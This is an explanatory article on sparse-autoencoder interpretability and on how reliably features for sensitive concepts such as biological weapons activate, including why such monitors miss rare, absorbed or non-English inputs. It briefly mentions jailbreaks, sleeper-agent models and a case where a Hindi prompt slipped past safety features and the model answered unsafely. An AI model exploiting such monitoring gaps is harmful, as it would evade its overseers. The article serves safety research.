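# Predicting which inputs activate sensitive concepts in a language model

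## What is a feature, and what would it mean to predict when one activates?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have found directions in the space of activations that respond to properties a person can recognise, such as a language, a famous bridge or a bug in a piece of code. They call such a direction a feature. Some features respond to sensitive subjects, such as biological weapons. This raises the practical questions of whether anyone can predict which inputs will activate such a feature, and how much its activation implies about what the model will write next.

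The questions took roughly this form in May 2024, when researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized model of that spring. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported a feature that they labelled "Developing biological weapons". The passages that activated it most strongly were general discussions of disease agents as weapons. They thought its existence should surprise nobody, since a model trained on very varied text will have met the subject many times, and they did not think it should change anyone's view of how dangerous the model was. The more interesting question, they wrote, was "when do these features activate?" They listed what they wanted to study next:

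- which features activate on the tokens that stand for Claude itself;
- which features must be active, or must stay inactive, for Claude to give advice on producing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- which features activate when someone asks about Claude's goals and values;
- which activate during jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get round a model's safety training;
- which activate in a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger, and how these relate to directions already known to predict its harmful behaviour;
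- which activate on questions about Claude's subjective experience;
- whether features can show that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) has made undesirable behaviour more likely.

The item on weapons includes an example of a claim that such research might one day support, namely that suppressing or activating the right features gives "high assurance" that Claude will not offer helpful advice on these topics. This is far stronger than the claim that a feature exists. We need some arithmetic to see what it would take to establish it.

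### Superposition

A single neuron, meaning one number in the list, usually doesn't correspond to a single concept in a language model, because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, as long as only a few of them are active at once.

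"Toy Models of Superposition" describes tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The drawback is interference, which means that reading along one feature's direction also picks up other features whose directions overlap with it. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, even when the neighbouring feature is absent. A network can filter out small false readings with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.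 The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

It is less certain how far the toy results carry over to large models, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise. They also had no settled definition of "feature". They considered defining it as any function of the input or any property a human can understand, but leaned towards a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

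### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained model nobody knows the directions beforehand, so researchers have to estimate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large stock. Take $x$ to be the activations at one token. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first computes a value for every feature:

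$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a pattern to compare with $x$, and the matching entry of $b_{enc}$ sets how good the match must be before the feature takes a value above zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$, plus a constant:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average, over a very large sample of tokens:

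$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The term on the left is the reconstruction error. The sum on the right is a sparsity penalty on every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise avoid it by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $d_i$ to compensate. The full set of learned features is the SAE's dictionary, and their number is its width. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

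The loss does not refer to meaning. A person or another language model labels each feature after training, by looking at the texts on which it takes high values and proposing what they share. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what SAEs are good for, defines a feature as a number and a concept as a characteristic that a text has or lacks. A feature is interpretable when its values follow the presence of a single concept. Calling something "the biological-weapons feature" is therefore a hypothesis that its values follow whether a text concerns biological weapons.

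A made-up example shows the arithmetic and one way the hypothesis can fail. Suppose a model has two dimensions and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: disease at (1, 0), weapons at (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking at (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder compares $x$ with these three directions, and all the constants are zero.

| What the text contains | Activations $x$ | Comparison with disease, weapons, cooking | Feature values after the ReLU |
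|---|---|---|---|
| disease 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| disease 2, weapons 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| disease 2, weapons 3 | (0.5, 2.6) | 0.5, 2, −2.5 | 0.5, 2, 0 |

The encoder gets the top row exactly right. In the middle row, weapons are present but the weapons feature is at zero because the disease content cancels it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss on that text is 0.90 (an error of 0.75 plus a penalty of 0.15). The true values, 2 and 1, would give a loss of only 0.30, but this encoder does not produce them. Changing the encoder's weapons row to ignore disease would fix the result for this text but double the interference from cooking. This toy example exaggerates the interference, since real activations have far more than two dimensions and the overlaps can be much smaller. Still, whether a feature activates can depend on what else is in the text as well as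 on the concept in its label.

### Measuring and manipulating a feature

A text activates a feature when the feature's value exceeds a threshold, which can be zero or some higher stated level. The choice of threshold changes the results. When Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade texts against feature labels, texts that activated a feature strongly matched its label well, and those that activated it weakly matched less well. Their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

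Given a threshold, two ratios describe how well a label fits. Precision is the share of activating texts that express the named concept. Recall is the share of texts expressing the concept on which the feature activates. Suppose 20 texts in a thousand discuss biological weapons, and the feature activates on 30 texts, including 15 of those 20. Precision is then 15/30, or 50%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. The false-positive rate, the share of the other 980 texts on which the feature activates, is only about 1.5%. For a rare subject, this rate can be low even when many of the activations are wrong, as half are here. Templeton and colleagues, who called precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity", found recall much harder to measure. Precision can be measured by reading texts that activate the feature, but recall requires an unbiased collection of texts that express the concept, and it is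 unclear where to get one.

Besides features, researchers can use probes to find concepts in a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from labelled examples, such as a few hundred requests about weapons and a few hundred about other things. Researchers have to name the property first, whereas an SAE produces millions of features without any labels. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are good for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, but that simpler methods have beaten them in large comparisons at detecting concepts already named. Biological weapons are a concept already named, so the comparison with probes matters here.

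Probes and SAEs read activations, while steering and ablation change them. In steering, researchers set a feature to a chosen value while the model runs, leave the rest of the activations unchanged, and compare the output with the normal one. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its observed maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. In ablation, researchers set a feature to zero to measure what it contributed.

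### Three kinds of prediction

If we already have a text, we can compute the feature's value instead of predicting it, by running the model up to the relevant layer and applying the encoder. A company can do this to monitor each user request as it arrives. Prediction matters for texts nobody has seen yet, such as the requests a model will receive after release, or the one odd phrasing in a billion that fails to activate a feature when it should.

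The least ambitious kind of prediction uses a description of a feature to judge whether it will activate on a new text. Someone reads the label "Developing biological weapons" and a text, guesses whether the feature will activate, and then runs the model to check. Peng and colleagues describe the standard way to automate this. A language model is given texts with high and low values of the feature and describes what distinguishes the high ones. A language model then marks further texts for that concept, and the score measures how well the marks agree with the feature's true values. A good score means that the label works on texts like those in the test. This is a limitation for the biological-weapons feature, because the published examples come from general web text and the SAE's training data contained no conversations between a user and an assistant.

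Characterising the whole set of activating inputs is much harder. It requires showing that every text of a certain kind activates the feature, or that no text outside that kind does. Sampling cannot settle such a claim, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of only ten tokens, and the texts of interest are longer. Researchers have to search deliberately for exceptions or reason from the model's weights.

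Estimating how often a feature activates falls between the two. It requires only the share of inputs in some stream that activate the feature, not a list of them. That share depends on the stream, so a rate measured on web pages may not hold for chat requests. Rare activations are hard to measure. If one request in a million activates a feature, a test on 10,000 requests will miss it about 99 times in 100, yet the feature will activate about ten times a day in a service that handles ten million requests daily.

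Doing one of these tasks well does not guarantee doing the others well. A label can be right about nearly every ordinary text and still be no help in predicting the strange ones. It is also possible to estimate accurately how often a feature activates without knowing which texts activate it. The example claim about weapons advice, with its "high assurance", requires the hardest of the three tasks, because the people who most want such advice have a motive to look for the exceptions.

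### From input to activation, and from activation to behaviour

Even a perfect prediction of when a feature activates would not show how the activation affects the model's behaviour, which needs separate evidence. Templeton and colleagues tested both for a feature that responds to errors in code. The feature activated on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. They pointed out that this established only what the feature responds to. They then artificially increased the feature's activation on a correct program, and the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist.

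That further experiment was needed to show that the feature had a function. They warned that in principle "a feature could consistently respond to something, and then have no function". Two years later, Shi and colleagues similarly argued that a network may not use a feature even if words describe it well. Their survey therefore places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of claims about features. Only work that intervenes on a feature and measures the change in behaviour reaches the upper end.

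The weapons claim requires both links to hold, and it also assumes that the dictionary contains a feature for the concept. A request in unfamiliar wording might leave the feature inactive while the model helps anyway. Or the feature might activate on a historian's question about an old weapons programme, where an informative answer does no harm. A feature can also activate when the model refuses. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for instructions on making an illegal drug, they estimated which features contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply. The top contributor was a general feature for harmful content, active on texts about drugs, theft and violence.

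## Does every dangerous concept have a feature of its own?

Some dangerous concepts almost certainly have no feature of their own. A model can give detailed information about a subject even when the dictionary built from its activations has no feature for it. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to list the boroughs of London, it named all of them, and it could name tens of streets in many of them. Yet their largest dictionary, with 34 million features, included one for only about 60% of the boroughs.

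To look for a concept's feature, the researchers gave the model a short prompt naming the concept and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude then described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. A feature that ranked sixth would have counted as missing, so true coverage may be somewhat higher than 60%. But given how an SAE is trained, we should expect some concepts to lack a feature of their own.

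### Rare concepts

The training loss is an average over tokens and doesn't depend on how dangerous a subject is. The dictionary has a fixed number of features with which to lower that average. Suppose a feature for an obscure pathogen would cut the loss by 0.5 whenever the pathogen comes up, which is on one token in ten million. That would lower the average loss by 0.00000005. A feature that separates two uses of the comma might cut the loss by only 0.001, but on one token in a thousand, which would lower the average twenty times as much. Training will therefore tend to favour the comma feature.

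Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects whether it has a feature, using 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name occurred in a proxy for the SAE's training data and checked whether each dictionary had a feature for it. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was similar across the categories, and always slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. The number in use is smaller than the dictionary's width because many features were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

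| Width of dictionary | Dead features | Features in use | A concept has an even chance of a feature at roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 token in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 token in 12 million |

(Some of the dead features may just be rare ones. A feature that activates once in twenty million tokens would be missed by a sample of that size about 60% of the time.)

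A made-up toxin whose name occurs once in five million tokens probably has no feature in the narrowest dictionary, where its frequency times the number of features in use is 0.2, well under the threshold of about 1. It probably has one in the widest dictionary, where the product is 2.4. For a second made-up toxin that occurs once in 500 million tokens, the product is only 0.024 even in the widest dictionary. Reaching the threshold would take around 500 million features in use, or a dictionary about 1.4 billion features wide if 65% of them were still dead.

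I would not rely on these numbers for weapons knowledge in particular, because the rule comes from things with unambiguous one-word names.

A procedure or a line of reasoning can appear in many wordings, and nobody has measured how often it must occur to get a feature. It is also unclear whether the SAE's training data or Claude's matters, since both were trained on similar mixtures of text.

A model's activations can identify a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. Similarly, a rare toxin might appear only as a combination of features for poisons, a plant and a laboratory technique. Someone watching for a single toxin feature would then miss the toxin.

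*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) says its dictionaries were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Claude, and that finding the rest with the same methods would take much more computation than training Claude had. Chris Olah reached a similar view in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), using San Francisco as an example. The dictionary had features for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections, of which there must be at least a hundred per neighbourhood. This suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million found so far. Olah called the missing features "dark matter" and thought that those below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough.

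### Splitting and absorption

Widening the dictionary adds features for rarer concepts, but it can also replace a single feature for a common concept with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. San Francisco had one feature in the 1-million dictionary, two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million dictionary. Anyone monitoring a split concept has to find all the pieces, though they are usually easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dictionary with one feature for words starting with a small "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Using both features detects the letter much better than using either one alone.

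The same paper describes a worse problem, feature absorption, in which a general feature stays at zero on some texts that plainly fit its label because a more specific feature has taken over its job. It arises when one concept always brings another with it. Every text about a particular nerve agent, say, is also a text about chemical weapons. Suppose the model represents "chemical weapons" and "this agent" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and that a text about the agent contains both at strength 1. An SAE can handle this in two ways:

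| Text | Separate features: weapons, agent | With absorption: weapons, agent |
|---|---|---|
| A debate on a chemical weapons treaty | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| An account of the nerve agent | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A recipe | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With absorption, the agent feature's direction is the sum of the two original directions, so it can reconstruct the activations for the second text by itself. Reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, but absorption lowers the sparsity penalty on that text from 2λ to 1.41λ, because the combined direction has length 1.41. Training therefore pushes the SAE to switch off the weapons feature whenever the agent is present.

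If 30 of every 100 texts on chemical weapons concern this agent, the recall of the weapons feature is 70%, and all of its misses fall on the agent. A zero on the weapons feature is then very weak evidence about whether a text concerns chemical weapons. Because the misses are not random, they may not average out over a long conversation, and a conversation about the agent could leave the feature at zero throughout.

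The arithmetic also suggests that the general feature is most likely to miss agents that have no civilian use and are common enough to have features of their own. A compound with ordinary industrial uses often appears in texts that don't mention weapons. A combined direction would reconstruct those texts badly, so absorption is less favored in training. If an agent is too rare to have its own feature, that feature can't absorb the general one, which should still activate on the agent. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on weapons.

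Chanin and colleagues tested absorption on spelling because the correct answer is always known. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with dictionaries that Google DeepMind had released for it. One feature appeared to be a good detector of words starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). It activated on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" activated instead. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore still using information about the first letter, but through a feature whose label didn't mention spelling.

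They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in SAEs that were wider or had fewer features active at once. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the general feature is inactive and one specific feature clearly dominates. A probe outperformed the best single feature from every SAE. In a toy model with four concepts, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only alongside another. This makes it hard to blame absorption on poor training. Absorption also helps explain why recall can fall as SAEs get wider, since each new specific feature can take texts away from a general one.

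### Dictionaries trained on one subject

If the problem is that dangerous subjects are rare in general text, one remedy is to train on text where they are common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a general SAE and a small sample of text on the chosen subject, search a large corpus for similar passages, and continue training the SAE on those passages. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of text. The resulting SAE captured more of the rare physics terms than one trained further on general text, and they found the same for toxic language.

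Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords. Keyword search did badly on physics questions in an instruction format, which differed from the papers in the sample. This matters for weapons because the most concerning requests may not resemble the documents researchers start from.

They also changed the loss so that the worst-reconstructed tokens count for more:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

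Here $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on token $i$, and $t$ sets how much extra weight high-loss tokens get. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one rare token has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.04, so the rare token barely affects it. The new loss is 1.43 with $t = 1$ and 4.54 with $t = 10$, and it approaches 5 as $t$ grows. Training can then make progress only by lowering the loss on the rare token. The resulting features cover more rare concepts but activate more broadly, so they are less suitable for controlling the model precisely.

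In the most practical test, Muhamed and colleagues used a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, and so relied on gender. They removed gender-related features and measured accuracy on the combination of gender and profession where the classifier did worst. Accuracy was 76.0% with the general dictionaries and 88.5% with the specialised ones. Most of that advantage disappeared when they also retrained the classifier, which raised accuracy to 89.0% and 89.5%. They did not test weapons knowledge, and their models were small.

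*Glyph* (2026) later applied the idea to medicine, training its dictionaries on clinical data and nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The smaller dictionaries have to cover broad concepts and the larger ones add finer distinctions, which is meant to keep broad concepts from being split into narrower ones and lost. A nested dictionary for weapons would be an obvious next step, but someone would still have to choose the starting texts, and any agent or method they didn't think to include could remain as rare in the retrieved text as before.

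### Do dictionaries find the model's own concepts?

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives reason to doubt our assumption so far that the model has a definite set of concepts and that a dictionary finds some of them. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to make the overall match as close as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

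Only 42% of features were shared between runs for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and only 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 features. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. Failing to find a feature for some agent in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence, since another run might well have produced one.

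The amount of disagreement depends on the SAEs' design and training. Wider dictionaries shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, like those Templeton and colleagues used, agreed more than the newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. The rarest features tended to be unshared, but so were many common ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations, and that we should not read it as a list of what the model truly uses. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that feature values can differ between runs even where the dictionaries look fairly stable. This is arguably the bigger problem for predicting activations, because the values determine whether a text passes a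 threshold.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could check which ones SAEs recovered. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. When the features varied in frequency, as they do in real text, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. The rarest features in this test were active on about one sample in 300,000, still far more often than the made-up toxin above.

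Real models offer no answer key, so for these they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had held part of the SAE at or near random values. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at random. Another let them move only a little from their random starting points, and a third fixed the encoder's patterns, which largely determine the texts that activate each feature. On standard tests with Gemma 2 2B, the restricted versions came close to the fully trained SAEs:

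| Test | Restricted versions | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels fit features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If a dictionary with largely random directions can get a label score of 0.87, a high score is poor evidence that a feature corresponds to one of the model's own concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a related effect in image models, where the score for matching features to known concepts rose steadily with dictionary size even when the SAE was untrained. A bigger dictionary has more features that could match a concept by chance.

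The restricted SAEs, however, were not wholly random, because the unrestricted parts of each version could still learn. Even the directions that could move only a little had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which left room for a learned component of up to 0.6 in another direction. That is a lot of room, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. It is also encouraging that TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the artificial test when all were equally common. And someone who only wants to detect weapons requests can judge a feature by its precision and recall on such requests, whether or not it is a natural unit of the model. Doubt about whether features are natural units is more damaging to the hope of listing everything dangerous that a model knows.

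*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a more direct defense of that hope. It assumes that each text's representation is a sum of a few items from a fixed stock of "atomic" features, and that texts combine these features in varied enough ways. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that any smaller dictionary that describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many features for some texts. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms will still recover the most common ones if training gets close to the lowest possible loss and allows a suitable number of active features. As the dictionary grows, it should keep these atoms and add rarer ones.

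The theory makes testable predictions. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of width 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary tested, up to width 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while a standard method that ignores sparsity mostly produced no shared features and at most 15%. The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold it alongside its more specific relatives. This happened in some cases, and in all three hierarchies examined (word prefixes, places and species), recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest dictionaries.

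That last result is hard to reconcile with the finding of Chanin and colleagues that absorption gets worse with width, but the two groups tested different things. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search, and they tuned sparsity with their theory in mind. Nobody has yet shown that a general weapons feature returns in a wide enough dictionary for a chat model. The theory also predicts that rare atoms appear last, so even if it is right, a dictionary could be stable and accurate about common subjects and still have no feature for an agent that the model has learned about.

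## How well does a feature's description predict what activates it?

A good label predicts a feature's strong activations on ordinary text fairly well. It predicts weak activations much less well, and it does little to show which texts will fit the label but not activate the feature. So even when a dictionary contains a feature for a dangerous concept, the feature's label doesn't reliably predict which inputs will activate it.

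### How features get their labels

People can't read the examples for millions of features, so language models write most of the labels, using the passages that activate each feature most strongly. To test a label, researchers give it to a language model with new text, have the model predict where the feature will activate, and compare those predictions with the feature's actual values.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure for single neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. Their test, simulation scoring, has the language model predict a value from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted values $s_t$ and the true values $a_t$:

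$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predicted and actual activations rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that the predictions are useless. Large values dominate the score, so a label can score very well while missing most of the tokens that activate the feature. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the feature takes the value 10 on two of them, 1 on ten of them and 0 on the rest. A label that predicts only the two strong activations scores 0.98, despite missing ten of the twelve activating tokens.

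Detection scoring, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measures only how well a label predicts whether a whole text activates the feature. This takes less compute and is closer to what someone monitoring requests wants to know, but the result depends heavily on the texts in the test. Suppose a feature activates only on texts about biological weapons, and the test contains 50 such texts and 50 random web pages, one of which is about biology. The label "biology" would be right 99 times out of 100. If the other 50 texts were all about ordinary biology, it would be right only half the time. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) addressed this problem in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They argued that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and tested them on sentences that closely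 resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, split each text into eight segments and had a language model predict which segments would activate the feature, a compromise between predicting every token and judging the whole text. On 1,058 safety-related features in a small Qwen model, the segment scores had a correlation of 0.8 with token-by-token scores, and the predicting model generated about 55% less text. They used this method to label and score 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

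The scores were low. Labels written by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.33, those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.29 and those by QwQ-32B 0.19. A correlation of 0.33 means the predictions account for about 11% of the variance in the feature's values. Weng and colleagues counted a feature as interpretable if its label scored above 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variance. Because the scores varied with the model that wrote the labels, a low score may reflect a poor description rather than a messy feature.

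To choose features, they wrote pairs of texts that differed only in whether a risky concept was present. A feature qualified if it activated on more than 20% of the texts that contained the concept, and if more than 75% of its activations fell on those texts rather than on the versions rewritten without it. They set the 20% recall threshold low because most features cover a narrow part of a category. A feature could therefore belong to "violence" and stay inactive on three-quarters of the violent texts, so someone who knew only its category would predict its activations badly.

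A narrow label with a relatively good score can still fail to predict activation on an obvious case. Weng and colleagues asked the Qwen model what each of 20 adult websites was for, and recorded the activations of three features whose labels concerned adult content and scored above 0.4. The model confidently classed OnlyFans as an adult site, yet all three features were barely active on its address. Only one of the three was mostly inactive on invented addresses that looked like those of adult sites, while the other two responded largely to surface patterns in the address.

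Labels also rarely indicate which languages a feature covers, so a reader can't tell from a label like "sexual exploitation" whether the feature will activate on a Hindi prompt. Templeton and colleagues found that their Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In a case study by Weng and colleagues, an English prompt about child sexual abuse activated features for exploitation and the model refused, but on a malicious Hindi prompt the relevant features were weak or inactive and the model did not respond safely.

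### Weak activations

Labels come mainly from a feature's strongest examples, but most activations are weak. Templeton and colleagues found that labels fit weak activations less well. They tested four features by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each, from 0 (the label has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the label fits the activating words cleanly). The feature for transport infrastructure, for instance, activated weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts. The researchers chose these four features because their meanings were straightforward, so labels may fit a typical feature less well.

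*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, argues that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". It compares the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature to calling water "the drowning liquid". According to the post, the median text that activates this feature is rated irrelevant to the bridge. The name fits fewer than 10% of the activations, an estimate made by eye from a graph.

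The practical worry is about alarms. The post imagines shutting down an AI whenever its code-error feature activates too much. Since that feature also activates on many things that are not errors, there would be too many false alarms, and raising the threshold would let real errors through. Some invented numbers for a biological-weapons feature show how bad this could be:

| Activations | Number | About biological weapons |
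|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 72 |
| Weak | 920 | 92 |
| All | 1,000 | 164 |

An alarm triggered by every activation would be right only 16% of the time. An alarm triggered only by strong activations would be right 90% of the time, but it would miss 92 of the 164 relevant texts (56%). Renaming the feature wouldn't change these numbers, but readers couldn't infer them from a name based on the top row.

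One reply to the post argued that counting every activation equally understates how well the label fits, because removing a feature's small values harms the model's predictions less than removing its large ones. It proposed weighting each activation by its size. If the strong activations in the table averaged 8 and the weak ones 0.5, texts about biological weapons would account for 57% of the total instead of 16%. Templeton and colleagues similarly expected very weak activations to mean little, and had found that setting them to zero could make features fit their labels better without making the reconstruction much worse.

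Weighting makes sense for describing what the feature mostly does inside the model, but it doesn't help predict whether a particular text will pass a threshold. The reply also raised the possibility that a concept such as deception appears as low values on several other features at once. Someone who ignored all weak activations would miss a dangerous subject that the model represented this way.

How much better labels could help depends on why weak activations fit the label less well. Templeton and colleagues listed several possibilities. An activation's strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or it might be lower for related ideas than for central ones. The label might be slightly wrong. The SAE might separate features imperfectly, or features with overlapping directions might interfere. If weak activations mark related ideas, a fuller label such as "the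 Golden Gate Bridge and, less strongly, other San Francisco landmarks" would predict many of them. If they come from interference, no description of a single concept will predict them, because they depend on whatever else the text contains.

### Texts that fit but leave the feature inactive

Low recall can result from a flaw in the label or in the feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature may represent something narrower than its label suggests. Such a feature will fail to activate on some texts chosen to match the label, even if it detects the narrower concept perfectly.

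Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using the label. For each feature, they searched two million tokens of text and collected 15 passages that activated it: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for higher values. Each passage included the ten tokens on either side of the activating token. They marked the activating tokens and had GPT-4.1-mini write new texts that shared what the passages had in common and varied in the same ways. They then ran ten new texts through the original model and measured the feature's recall as the fraction that activated it.

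This is recall on texts that resemble the feature's known examples, and it could be much higher than recall on the whole concept. A feature for harmful requests could score 1.0 here and still miss every harmful request in a style that its examples don't include. When Tian and colleagues added an automatic label to the prompt in early trials, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They thought the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

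The main test used a dictionary of about one million features for Gemma 2 2B. In a random sample of 10,000 features, 2,061 passed two filters, and most of these had high recall. Recall correlated weakly (0.24) with how well an automatic label predicted activations, and hardly at all with how often the feature activated. Of the features that passed, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these well-labelled features, 82 had recall of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had recall of 0.2 or less. Eight had recall of zero, although for three of them the new texts may have failed to activate the feature because they opened with the activating words, with no context before them.

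A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written bad texts. To check this, human raters compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that had activated it. They judged only one of the 62 to be unrelated. At least one rater was an author of the paper, and with only 24 real examples, the 83% could easily be ten points too high or too low. Still, the raters could tell good matches from bad ones, since they classed all 16 texts written for a different feature as unrelated or weakly related. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from badly written texts.

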